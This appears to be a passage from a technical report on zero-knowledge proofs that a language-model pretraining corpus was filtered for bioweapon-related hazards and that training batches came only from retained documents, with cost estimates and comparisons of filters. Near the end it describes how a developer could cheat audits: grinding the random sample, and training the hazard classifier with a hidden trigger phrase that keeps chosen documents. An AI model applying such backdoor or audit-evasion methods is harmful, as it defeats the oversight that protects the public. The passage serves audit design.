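
The classifier's activations, the intermediate values it computes from a document, differ from one document to the next, so the prover cannot reuse them across documents. At 1.15 billion checks per document, 1.5 billion documents require about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ checks.

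The activations also take up a lot of memory. Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers for a single 16,384-token text in the 32-billion-parameter model, too many to fit in the memory of the GPU or the server. The prover therefore works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values it has no room to store.

On ordinary processors, memory limits how many cores can do useful work. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) ran zkGPT on a server with 192 cores. It gained little speed beyond 16 cores because the extra ones were waiting for data from memory. Their system, zkComposer, splits GPT-2 into its 12 transformer blocks and proves them at the same time. Neighbouring proofs use the same commitment to the activations that pass between them, so the prover cannot end one block with one set of values and start the next with another. For an input of 64 tokens,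 zkComposer reduced the proving time from 147.7 to 30.6 seconds.

A corpus is easier to split than a model because its documents do not depend on each other. Different groups of cores can prove different documents without any commitments between them. Memory limits how many proofs can run at once, since one zkGPT proof of 64 tokens needed 240 gigabytes. zkComposer can also prove the 12 blocks one after another, which reduces this to 32 gigabytes but takes about twice as long as the original zkGPT proof. The 756-gigabyte server would then have room for more than 20 proofs at once, although they would still compete for memory access.

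### One certificate for the whole corpus

Recursive proofs can combine all these results into one certificate. Suppose the developer divides the corpus into batches of 1,024 neighbouring documents, so that each batch is a complete branch of the Merkle tree. The proof for a batch makes three values public:

- the root of that branch of the corpus
- the commitment to the filter, including the threshold
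- the root of the filter's decisions for those documents

Within the batch, the blocklist proof marks about 100 documents for the classifier, and the classifier proof must cover exactly those positions. The circuit that joins the two proofs must check both a zkVM proof and a sumcheck proof.

A recursive proof then combines two neighbouring batches. It shows that both batch proofs are valid and contain the same filter commitment. It also hashes the two branch roots into one root and the two decision roots into another. After 24 rounds of combining, one proof remains. The verifier checks it and compares its roots and filter commitment with the published ones.

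The final root also shows that the developer did not skip a document. In the tree of four documents from the background section, suppose d₃ is hazardous and the developer wants to keep it without running the classifier on it. The developer could prove the batch of d₁ and d₂ and use that proof twice. But the combined root would then be H(h₁₂, h₁₂), which differs from the published root, H(h₁₂, h₃₄).

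A tree with 34 levels has room for about 17.2 billion documents, so more than 2 billion places in the example are empty. The developer has to fill them with a fixed public value that the circuit recognises. Otherwise the developer could claim that a place holding a hazardous document was empty.

Recursion adds work because the prover must also prove the verifier's computation, which is largely hashing in Solberg's system. Solberg cut the number of hashes needed to verify a 4,096-token proof from 17.8 million to 4.2 million and built a circuit that proves each one in 2.8 microseconds. At that speed, proving the hashes would add about 12 seconds to the original 92.5. But Solberg has built only part of the recursive system, so the full overhead is unknown. *NanoZK* suggests folding instead, which merges two statements about the same circuit into one before proving either. Padding the documents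 to the same length would let them all use the same circuit, as folding requires.

Combining the proofs also makes it easier to keep the documents secret. The developer publishes only the last proof, so only that one needs to be zero-knowledge. The others can leak information about their witnesses as long as they stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can use Solberg's prover for them, which is fast but not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that publishing about 20,000 of its proofs directly would reveal a secret model's weights. Running the classifier on 1.5 trillion tokens would require 366 million proofs, at 4,096 tokens each.

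### Measured proving speeds

Most published speeds are for models that generate text rather than classify it. A speed for generated tokens would be misleading if each token needed its own proof.

DeepProve, the system by Gailly and colleagues, proves the finished text as a whole, which takes about as much work as proving a single pass over it. Sable also proves a whole text at once. zkComposer's timings are for a single pass over an input.

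FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, is the closest match to the hazard classifier. By default, it proves which token a model would choose next given a window of 1,024 tokens. The classifier similarly reads about 1,000 tokens and gives one score. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge and hide the model's weights. A proof for the hazard filter would also have to hide the documents and tie them to the committed corpus.

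| System and source | Model | Hardware | Tokens per minute | How it handles them | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2, 0.124 billion parameters | CPU server | 174 | Generated text, proved as a whole | Peak speed |
| DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | CPU server | 86 | Generated text, proved as a whole | Peak speed |
| zkComposer, Sanjaya and colleagues | GPT-2, 0.124 billion | 192-core CPU server | 125 for a 64-token input, 174 for 256 tokens | Reads them in parallel | Commits to the weights again for each proof |
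| *NanoZK* | Single blocks up to 128 numbers wide | One CPU | – | Reads them in parallel | GPT-2 is only a projection, at about 14 minutes per pass |
| zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | One A100 | 750 | Reads them in parallel | Adds up separate timings of the main operations |
| Sable, Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 2,660 | Generated text, proved as a whole | No zero knowledge, recursion incomplete |
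| FlashProve, reported by Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | One H100 | 6,660 | Reads them in parallel | Proves one output token per window |

Xia and colleagues report the hardware used for DeepProve and note that its speeds are peak speeds on the faster of two machines. DeepProve reached 1,855 tokens a minute with several machines working together. Using several machines shortens the wait but does not reduce the total machine time.

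The GPU systems are much faster than the CPU systems, even with far larger models. Measured in tokens times parameters, Sable handles about 4,000 times as much per minute as DeepProve does with GPT-2. Part of this difference comes from the hardware, but zkLLM, which ran on an older GPU, also takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. Xia and colleagues list a speed similar to Sable's for a 31-billion-parameter model, citing a vendor's blog post that hasn't been peer-reviewed.

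The systems' own makers reported all these speeds, and a rerun of zkGPT gives reason to be cautious about them. With 16 threads, Sanjaya and colleagues measured 160.5 seconds for 64 tokens, compared with the 21.8 seconds that Qu and colleagues reported, probably for 32 tokens.

The fastest provers also change the model slightly, because they replace its fractions with integers. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions. Solberg's integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

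### The cost for 1.5 trillion tokens

At DeepProve's speed of 174 tokens a minute, proving the classifier's run on 1.5 trillion tokens would take one server about 16,400 years. At its speed with Gemma 3, it would take 33,000 years. The classifier is larger than the models proved at these speeds, so its proof would probably take longer still. Even at the faster speed, finishing in three months would take about 66,000 servers. A developer would therefore need a GPU prover.

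In Liang and colleagues' benchmarks on a single A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, a 512-token input took 41.0 seconds for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 15.7 seconds for one with 0.125 billion. The classifier has 0.4 billion parameters, so it should take longer than the smaller model. Scaling the larger model's time in proportion to parameters would give too low an estimate, about 13 seconds, because much of the work depends on the number of tokens and attention heads rather than the number of weights.

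Interpolation gives a better estimate. Between 0.125 and 13 billion parameters, a 104-fold increase, the proving time rose 8.3-fold, to 130.6 seconds. On a smooth curve between these two points, proving one run of the classifier would take about 27 seconds. If the classifier reads each document in two pieces, there are 3 billion pieces, and proving them all would take 22.5 million GPU-hours and cost $45 million at $2 an hour. Without the blocklist, the classifier would have to read all 15 billion documents, which would raise the cost to $450 million. Both estimates are optimistic for this proof system because they leave out the work of linking the operations.

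FlashProve suggests a much lower cost. On one H100, it processes 111 tokens a second, so a 1,024-token window takes about 9.2 seconds and costs about half a cent. Proving 1.5 billion documents, at one window each, would cost $7.7 million. That estimate is for a model that uses 16 billion parameters per token, 40 times as many as the classifier has, so proving the classifier's runs should cost less.

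FlashProve would need some adaptation for this many documents, because its hiding commitment to the weights works for at most 688,127 batches. With 24 windows in each batch, 1.5 billion documents would need 91 such commitments, and the developer would have to prove that they all contain the same classifier.

Sable's proving speed implies an even lower estimate. For the 16,384-token text, it proved about 700 billion lookups in 398 seconds, or 1.76 billion a second. At that rate, the classifier's 1.15 billion checks would take about 0.65 seconds per document. The whole corpus would take 273,000 GPU-hours and cost about $550,000. This estimate assumes a check in the classifier takes as much work as a lookup in Sable, and leaves out the recursion and the final zero-knowledge proof.

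| Basis of the estimate | 1.5 billion documents | 15 billion documents, without the blocklist |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve's speed with GPT-2 | 16,400 server-years | 164,000 server-years |
| Liang and colleagues' benchmarks, interpolated to 0.4 billion parameters | $45 million | $450 million |
| FlashProve's speed with a much larger model | $7.7 million | $77 million |
| Sable's lookups per second | $550,000 | $5.5 million |

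The FlashProve figure is the most useful for planning because it comes from zero-knowledge proofs of a complete model. It also includes a large margin for the size of the model, which may cover the extra work of hiding the documents and combining the proofs. A developer could therefore expect to pay a few million dollars for the classifier if it keeps the blocklist. This is an estimate, because none of these systems' makers reports a proof over a corpus.

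### Proving a random sample

The developer could avoid most of this computation by proving the classifier's decisions only for a random sample of documents. The auditor would draw the sample after the developer has committed to its decisions, as in the audit of revealed documents, but would see only the proofs, not the documents.

Suppose a share f of the documents has false decisions. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − f, so k independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. To reduce this to 1 per cent, the auditor needs

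k = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 4.6 / f.

If the developer wrongly kept 100,000 of the 15 billion documents, f is 1 in 150,000 and k is about 690,000. At the speed interpolated from Liang and colleagues' benchmarks, each document takes 54 seconds and costs 3 cents, so the sample costs about $21,000. At FlashProve's speed, the sample costs $3,500.

The developer can reduce this further by proving the blocklist for the whole corpus, which takes much less computation than proving the classifier. This proof identifies the 1.5 billion documents that need the classifier, so the auditor can limit the sample to those. The same 100,000 false decisions are ten times as common in this smaller group, so 69,000 proofs are enough and cost about $2,100.

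The developer must not know the sample before it commits to the decisions, or it could falsify only decisions outside the sample. *NanoZK* makes the same point about checking a selection of a model's layers, and recommends deriving the selection from a hash of the commitments. Deriving the sample this way is risky when it has a 1 per cent chance of missing every false decision. The developer could compute the sample privately and, if it included a false decision, change one document's random number and try again. Each attempt takes only about 34 hashes to update the corpus root, and roughly one in a hundred would succeed. This kind of attack is known as grinding, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on proving randomly selected layers of language models, includes an experiment on it.

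An unpredictable public source of randomness, such as a lottery drawn after the commitment, would prevent grinding. Alternatively, the auditor could make the sample large enough that retrying is impractical. With 832,000 proofs instead of 69,000, each attempt would have a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of succeeding. This would cost about $25,000.

Checking only some of the classifier's layers for each sampled document would not improve the auditor's chances for the same total work. A developer can falsify a decision by changing the computation in a single layer. Checking a random half of the layers halves the work per document, but it also halves the chance of detecting the change, so the auditor would need to sample twice as many documents.

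The fewer false decisions there are, the more proofs the auditor needs to be 99 per cent sure of finding one:

| False decisions | Proofs if the auditor draws from all 15 billion documents | Proofs if the auditor draws from the classifier's 1.5 billion | Cost of the smaller sample at 3 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 690,000 | 69,000 | $2,100 |
| 15,000 | 4.6 million | 460,000 | $14,000 |
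| 100 | 675 million | 68 million | $2 million |
| 1 | 14.85 billion | 1.485 billion | $45 million |

The last two rows assume that the auditor never draws the same document twice. To be 99 per cent sure of finding a single false decision, the auditor has to draw 99 per cent of the documents, so sampling saves almost no work. Only a proof that covers every document can show that the retained corpus contains no document that the classifier classifies as hazardous.

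## Choosing a filter that is both good and provable

A proof that every document was filtered is only as useful as the classifier that did the filtering. A larger classifier may recognise more of the hazardous documents, but proving that it ran correctly takes more computation, so a developer has to consider both when choosing a filter.

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. A filter that removes everything has perfect recall and very low precision. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so a filter with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 scores 0.67.

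### A blocklist with and without a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist that the worked example copies by having Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on topics close to biological weapons. They kept 6,178 terms, each with at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in such papers rather than in general biology papers. A document with two or more of these terms goes to ModernBERT-Large, an encoder with about 0.4 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on 198,000 labelled documents.

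The blocklist had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 58 per cent on labelled test papers. When the test also included web pages, precision fell to 44 per cent and recall stayed the same. The description of ModernBERT gives no precision or recall, only a removal threshold of 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two stages together removed only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents at a threshold of 0.5.

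O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion contained more science and instructions. They evaluated the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, after dropping 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model does not see the options, and its answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both versions.

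| Filter on the first 500 billion tokens | Filter on the last 50 billion | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The blocklist alone reduced hazardous knowledge about as much as the two stages together. A developer could therefore drop the classifier, which is the most expensive part of the proof, and prove only the blocklist and the hashing for $35,000 to $520,000. However, the blocklist alone removes more harmless text. It removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the first phase and 9.4 per cent in the second, where adding ModernBERT reduced the share to 5 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues concluded from the small effect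 on most benchmarks that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much, but filtering too much might be the bigger problem for a company that sells its model to biologists.

Building and running the two-stage filter took 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83 per cent of the training computation. About 70 per cent of those operations went into building the filter, mostly into generating and labelling examples. A proof that the filter ran doesn't have to cover the work of building it.

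### Anthropic's classifiers

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt describing the forbidden content, had an F1 score of 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94.

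At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which cut its advantage over guessing by a third. The model showed no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, code and prose.

Chen and colleagues also tried running Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step after the small model. This had the higher F1 score, but the trained model had slightly more knowledge about weapons than with the small model alone. They suspect that the test documents made the F1 scores misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written those documents as answers to exam questions, so they may have had little in common with real web pages.

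### Filtering single tokens

A harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the tokens that a classifier flagged and kept the rest of the document. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. To match the largest filtered model on medical text, an unfiltered model needed 1/7,000 of the training computation when the filter removed tokens and 1/30 when it removed whole documents.

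Their measure of resistance to later tampering also favoured token filtering, but an independent comparison found a smaller advantage. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with up to 1 billion parameters and found that undoing token filtering took 1.3 to 2.2 times as much medical text as undoing document filtering. Their own method, which periodically trains the model to predict the removed documents badly, raised this to 20 times in the largest model. Because that method uses the removed documents, a developer that adopted it could no longer claim to have trained only on the retained corpus. Filtering may also protect some kinds of model much less than others. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that relatively little further training reversed its effects.

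Filtering tokens instead of whole documents requires 15 trillion keep-or-remove decisions, which take up about 1.9 terabytes at one bit each. The proof must also compare each token's score with the threshold, but this adds only about a thousand range checks to a document that already needs hundreds of millions. A bigger problem is that a blocklist may no longer let most documents skip the classifier. In the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, only 23 per cent of documents had no medical tokens, although fewer documents would contain tokens related to a narrower hazard.

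Rathi and Radford tested two ways of dropping a token. In loss masking, the model still reads the flagged token but does not learn to predict it. In removal, a neutral marker replaces the token. Only removal fits the claim that hazardous text stayed out of training.

The classifiers' computation is reported only as a small fraction of that used for pretraining, but their architecture allows an estimate of the computation a proof would need. Each classifier is a pair of small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, with a linear classifier on top. The smaller pair has 122 million parameters in total and scored 0.880 on web text, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, which has more than three times as many parameters. A larger pair, built from models of 224 million parameters each, scored 0.894.

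For the worked example's classifier, the prover needs two checks for each attention score and about 16 for each number in a layer's matrix. By the same count, the smaller pair needs about 320 million checks per document and the larger pair needs 1.18 billion, so raising the F1 score by 0.014 takes 3.7 times as many checks.

### Quality against proving cost

The table below uses the speed of Solberg's prover, Sable, for the classifier proofs, which gave the lowest of the earlier estimates. Based on Liang and colleagues' benchmarks, the proofs would take 20 to 80 times as much compute. Anthropic has not published the sizes of its classifiers, so the table uses assumed sizes of 0.4 billion parameters for the small one and 40 billion for the large one.

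| Filter | Reported F1 | Documents the classifier reads | Cost of the classifier proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone, O'Brien and colleagues | 0.61–0.73 | None | None |
| Blocklist and ModernBERT, O'Brien and colleagues | Not given for both stages | 1.5 billion | $0.55 million |
| Smaller pair, Rathi and Radford | 0.880 for tokens | 15 billion | $1.5 million |
| Larger pair, Rathi and Radford | 0.894 for tokens, 0.941 for documents | 15 billion | $5.6 million |
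| Small fine-tuned model, Chen and colleagues | 0.94 | 15 billion | $5.5 million |
| Prompted large model, Chen and colleagues | 0.96 | 15 billion | $190 million |

The F1 scores come from different tests, so they aren't comparable across studies. F1 is also a poor guide to how the trained model will behave. The blocklist has the worst F1 in the table, yet filtering with it reduced the model's score on one version of WMDP-Bio to the level of guessing. Its F1 is low because of poor precision, which means that it removes harmless text, not that it lets hazardous text through.

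### The price of two more points

A developer who keeps the blocklist could raise F1 from 0.94 to 0.96 by replacing the small classifier with the large one. If each classifier's precision equals its recall, the small one misses 6 per cent of the hazardous documents that reach it and the large one misses 4 per cent. With 100,000 such documents, the large classifier would remove 2,000 more.

Running a model with 100 times the parameters takes about 100 times the computation, but proving time grows more slowly. If the trend in Liang and colleagues' benchmarks continued to 40 billion parameters, the cost of the proof for 1.5 billion documents would rise from $45 million to about $370 million. Sable's measured speed with a 32-billion-parameter model implies a cost of $19 million, compared with $550,000 for the small classifier. Provably removing each additional hazardous document would therefore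 cost between $9,000 and $160,000.

The developer could remove many of the same documents by lowering the small classifier's threshold, which adds nothing to the proof because the threshold is just one number in one comparison. A lower threshold would also remove more harmless documents, but Rathi and Radford found that even poor classifiers can filter well at a low enough threshold, provided the trained model is large enough to learn other subjects from what remains. Given the disappointing results of Anthropic's experiment with a second step, running the large classifier on every document doesn't look worthwhile.

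### Ways to make a good filter cheaper to prove

A cascade can limit the large classifier to documents whose first score is close to the threshold. If these are 1 per cent of the 1.5 billion documents, the additional proof costs between $190,000 and $3.7 million. For every other document, the prover uses one or two range checks to show that the first score fell outside the uncertain range. But a cascade can't catch a hazardous document that an earlier stage scored as clearly safe. A blocklist with 98 per cent recall followed by a classifier with 94 per cent recall would catch only about 92 per cent of hazardous documents, if their errors are independent.

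In distillation, a large model labels a sample of documents, and a small classifier is trained to reproduce those labels. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 web documents, which took 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about $70 of computing at the speed of Meta's GPUs. The labeling is done before the developer commits to the filter, so the proof doesn't have to include the large model. However, the small classifier also learns the large model's mistakes. When Rathi and Radford trained classifiers on labels from a weak model, the document classifiers performed worse than the weak model, but the token classifiers performed better.

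Changing the activation saves less. Rathi and Radford's models use ReLU², which replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the rest, so the circuit can do the squaring with a multiplication. Activations took only about a tenth of the proving time in Liang and colleagues' benchmarks. The developer would also have to pretrain a new base model, though for the smaller pair that took only about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, in theory a few GPU-hours.

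Low-precision weights make ordinary inference much faster, but they speed up proving less. Most of the computation in a proof comes from lookups, and the number of lookups depends mainly on how many values the circuit rounds, not on how many bits each weight has. Lower precision does allow smaller tables and commitments that take less computation, but it also changes more of the classifier's decisions.

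Shorter inputs reduce the number of checks needed for the softmax in attention, which is the largest item. Splitting a 1,000-token document into four pieces cuts the number of attention scores to a quarter and the total number of checks by half, from 1.15 billion to about 580 million. But the classifier then has less context, and it may need a whole page to distinguish the medical meaning of "virus" from the computer security one. Splitting also creates more chances for a false alarm if one flagged piece is enough to remove the whole document, as in O'Brien and colleagues' filter.

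### Disagreement near the threshold

The prover works with an integer version of the classifier, whose rounding shifts each score slightly. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes the effect in reward models, which score the answers of language models. If m is the distance between the original score and the threshold, and the rounding error is random with standard deviation σ, the decision flips with probability

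Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a distance of one σ this is 16 per cent, at two it is 2.3 per cent, and at four it is 0.003 per cent. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, between 89 and 100 per cent of all flips happened within two σ.

Adding up this probability over all documents gives about 0.8ρσ expected flips, where ρ is the number of documents per unit of score near the threshold. If ρ is 30 million and σ is 0.05, about 1.2 million documents flip, and the integer version keeps about 600,000 that the original would have removed. More precise arithmetic can greatly reduce the number of flips. *NanoZK* measured an error of 0.00014 after replacing the nonlinear functions in a small 12-layer transformer with 16-bit tables. If the classifier's score had an error of that size, only about 3,400 documents would flip.

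The developer can also lower the integer version's threshold by two σ. With the same numbers, this reduces the wrongly kept documents from 600,000 to about 13,000 but removes another 3 million documents. No such margin is completely safe. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found that most disagreements were close to the decision boundary, but one 8-bit method also changed a few answers that the original model had given with almost complete confidence.

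A value outside the range of a lookup table causes a different failure, because the prover has no valid row to use. *ZKTorch* (2025), a compiler that turns models into proof circuits, avoids this in softmax by subtracting the largest score before taking exponentials. A developer needs a rule for any remaining cases, and the safest is to remove the document.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how often the integer version of a filter disagrees with the original, because new errors and corrections cancel out. Suppose the integer version misses 30 hazardous documents that the original caught, and catches 30 that the original missed. Its accuracy is unchanged, but 60 decisions have flipped. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), most compressed models stayed within 1 per cent of the original's accuracy, yet a 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights changed 3 to 8 per cent of its answers.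 *HiFA4* (2026) therefore counts harmful and helpful flips separately. A hazard filter needs the same separation, since keeping a hazardous document is worse than removing a harmless one.

The developer could compare the two classifiers on the whole corpus instead of a sample. Also running the original classifier on all 1.5 billion documents would cost at most about $157,000, at the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run. Before committing to the raw corpus, the developer could then delete every document that the original rejects but the integer version keeps, just as it can delete duplicates.

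The developer still has to filter with the integer version. If the developer filtered with the original and proved the integer version, no valid proof could support any decision on which the two differed, and a single such decision would make the statement about the whole corpus false. Integer arithmetic also gives the same result on every GPU, so an auditor who reran the filter would get the same decisions.

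### Testing whether the classifier recognises hazards

A developer can prove that a classifier ran on every document even if the classifier is useless. Finding out whether it recognises hazards requires testing it on documents whose correct labels are known. The auditor should choose these documents and keep them secret until the developer has committed to the filter, because otherwise the developer could train the classifier on them.

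If the classifier is secret, the developer can prove its decisions in such a test for only about $300, assuming 10,000 hazardous documents at the earlier estimate of 3 cents each. A test of that size measures a recall of 94 per cent to within about half a percentage point. With 1,000 documents, the margin is about 1.5 points, which is too wide to distinguish reliably between 94 and 96 per cent.

Finding suitable documents is harder. Chen and colleagues' synthetic test gave the wrong ranking, and O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist lost precision once the test included web pages. A good test therefore needs real documents from the kind of corpus the developer filters, including forum posts, lecture notes and text in languages other than English, labeled by people who know the subject. Chen and colleagues also read samples of flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove.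 That checks precision, but checking recall requires looking for hazards among the documents the filter kept.

Even a good labelled test can miss deliberate cheating. A developer could train the classifier to accept any document that contains a rare phrase, then add the phrase to the documents it wants to keep. The classifier would score normally on the auditor's documents, so the auditor would also have to examine how the developer trained it.

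## Proving that batches came only from the retained corpus

After filtering, a program called the data loader feeds the retained corpus to the model. It orders the tokenised documents and cuts them into fixed-length sequences, and each training step uses one batch of these sequences. The developer has to prove that the data loader produced every batch and that its input contained only retained documents.

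Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, in batches of about 16 million tokens. If every batch in the worked example holds 2,048 sequences of that length, the 15.6 trillion tokens fill 1.9 billion sequences of about eight documents each, and training takes 930,000 steps.

### The exact statement

Let R be the root of the retained corpus, P the loader's code and s the random seed that determines the order. The developer claims to know documents with root R such that, for every step t and every place k in the batch,

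sequence(t, k) = P(documents, s, t, k).

The seed s is public, along with the roots and the code.

To keep hazardous text out, a verifier only needs to check that every document in a batch lies under R and that the batch contains that document's own text. The order of the documents matters for other reasons. A developer free to choose it could skip most of the corpus or train on one document a million times, though neither would add anything the filter had rejected.

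### Paths, lists and seeds

The most direct method is to check a Merkle path for every document the loader reads. This requires 15.6 billion paths of 34 hashes each, or 5.3 × 10¹¹ hashes. If SHA-256 runs as a compiled program at 57 cycles per byte, the hashes take 1.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles and cost $77,000 at the Boundless price.

Most of this work is repeated, because neighbouring documents share nearly all of their paths. The developer can instead rebuild the whole tree once, which takes only 15 billion hashes, and then compare the list of documents in corpus order with the list in training order. The comparison works like the check on a zkVM's memory log. Suppose the retained documents have hashes 3, 8 and 5, and the loader reads them in the order 8, 5, 3. The check subtracts each hash from a random number r and multiplies the results. If r is 10, the first list gives (10 − 3)(10 − 8)(10 − 5)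 = 70, and the second gives the same factors in a different order, so its product is also 70. If the developer had replaced the last document the loader read with one whose hash is 6, the second product would be 40.

A permutation argument proves that the loader read every document in the retained corpus exactly once. A lookup argument treats the retained corpus as a table and counts how often the loader used each row, so it allows repeats and omissions but still excludes any document outside the corpus. Either argument compares about 31 billion list entries and costs about $120, plus $2,200 to rebuild the tree.

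With a seed, the developer does not have to record the order. For example, it can hash the seed together with each document's number and sort the documents by the result. If three documents get the values 61, 12 and 40, the loader reads the second, then the third, then the first. A verifier who knows the seed can work out the order of all the document numbers without seeing any text. At 10 million hashes a second, the hashing takes less than half an hour. If the verifier wants a short proof instead, the circuit has to compute the hashes, which costs another $2,300. The seed determines only the order of the document numbers, so the developer still needs paths or a list comparison to show which text each number refers to.

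| What the developer proves | Work | Cost at $0.04 per billion cycles |
|---|---|---|
| The text in the batches matches the document hashes (needed with every method) | 60 TB of hashing | $140,000 |
| Membership, with a path for each document | 5.3 × 10¹¹ hashes | $77,000 |
| Membership, with one comparison of lists | 15 billion hashes, 31 billion list entries | $2,300 |
| Order, from a seed | 15.6 billion hashes | $2,300 in addition |

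The largest cost is hashing the text, which the developer has already done once for the filter proof and has to repeat for the batches. With Poseidon, this hashing would cost $11,000. Even the most expensive combination comes to about $220,000, or 0.2 per cent of the cost of the training run. At the price of the rented H100, it comes to under $3 million.

A simpler option for a developer that reads its corpus only once is to shuffle the retained documents before committing to them, so that their order in the tree is the order of training. Each batch is then a run of about 17,000 neighbouring documents. The proof that the retained corpus is exactly what passed the filter can still work after the shuffle, because it compares the two lists regardless of order.

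If a training run uses only part of the retained corpus, it matters who chooses the seed. A developer could try thousands of seeds and keep one that leaves out documents it dislikes. Drawing the seed from public randomness after the commitment would prevent this, as it does for an auditor's sample.

### What real data loaders do

The proof must account for packing, in which the loader joins documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cuts the stream every 8,192 tokens. A document can therefore start in one sequence and finish in the next. Proving only that each token in the batch occurs somewhere in the retained corpus is not enough. Every word of a protocol for growing a pathogen also occurs in some harmless document, so a developer could assemble the protocol one token at a time and still pass.

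The proof therefore has to follow whole documents. Each row of the training list holds a document number, a position in that document and a token. The next row must hold the next position in the same document. When the document ends, the list must continue with the end-of-document marker and then the first position of the next document in the declared order. Some loaders discard the end of a document that doesn't fit in a sequence. For those loaders, the rule must also allow a skip to the next document, but only at the end of a sequence.

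Tokenising adds little work to the proof, since the prover can decode the tokens and compare them with the text, as described for the zkVM. The developer could also commit to documents as lists of tokens and decode them inside the filter proof, so the batch proof would involve only tokens.

Developers also mix sources by weight. Suppose a collection of mathematics makes up 1 per cent of the retained corpus, or 150 billion tokens, and the developer wants it to supply 4 per cent of training. The loader must then draw 624 billion tokens from it, reading each document about four times. A permutation argument over the whole corpus would fail on this run, so the developer needs the lookup version, which includes the counts in the witness. If the developer has promised that no document appears more than five times, one range check per document proves that too.

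The data mixture may change during the run. Meta raised the share of mathematical and non-English text while training Llama 3, and added more recent web pages in the later stages. To change the sampling weights, the developer only has to publish a dated amendment with the new weights and the step at which they take effect. New web pages were not in the original raw corpus, so they have to go through the filter proof and get their own root before the loader may use them. If the developer could backdate amendments, it could write a schedule afterwards to match whatever order it had used, though it still couldn't include an unfiltered document.

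Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, or nearly eight a day. After each one, the job goes back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. The loader reads the same batches again if its position was saved too; otherwise, some documents come up twice and others never. Engineers also sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint on purpose and skip batches that seemed to make training unstable. The developer can leave discarded steps out of the proof because they had no effect on the final weights. But it has to prove an unbroken sequence of steps from the starting weights to the final ones, with a rule for where the loader resumes after each restart.

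The developer cannot reconstruct most of this a year later, so it has to log it during the run:

| Artefact | Use in the proof |
|---|---|
| Tokenised retained corpus, with the random numbers in its commitment | Witness for every batch |
| Code of the tokeniser and loader, with all settings | Fixes P |
| Seeds, source weights and dated amendments | Fix the order |
| Document numbers in the order the loader actually read them | Witness if the seed does not reproduce the order |
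| Root of each batch | Ties the batch to its training step |
| Loader position at each checkpoint, and every restart | Identify the steps that led to the final weights |

Only the corpus itself takes up much space. The batch roots take up 30 megabytes and the list of document numbers about 66 gigabytes. The list is worth keeping even with a seed, because large loaders run many processes at once and a delay in one of them could change the order. The developer could still prove membership from the list if that happened.

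### Tying the batches to the weights

The proofs so far cover the logged batches but don't show that the model trained on them. A developer could log 930,000 clean batches, prove that every document in them came from the retained corpus, and then add one hazardous sequence to each batch before it reaches the GPUs. The membership proof would still be valid. To rule this out, the proof of each weight update has to take the same batch root as its input, so that a batch with any other contents would produce a different update.

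*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. The company proves that it carried out each step of gradient descent on its committed data. It also proves, for each training record, whether that record is in a set the bank committed to beforehand. An auditor checks both kinds of proof without seeing any records.

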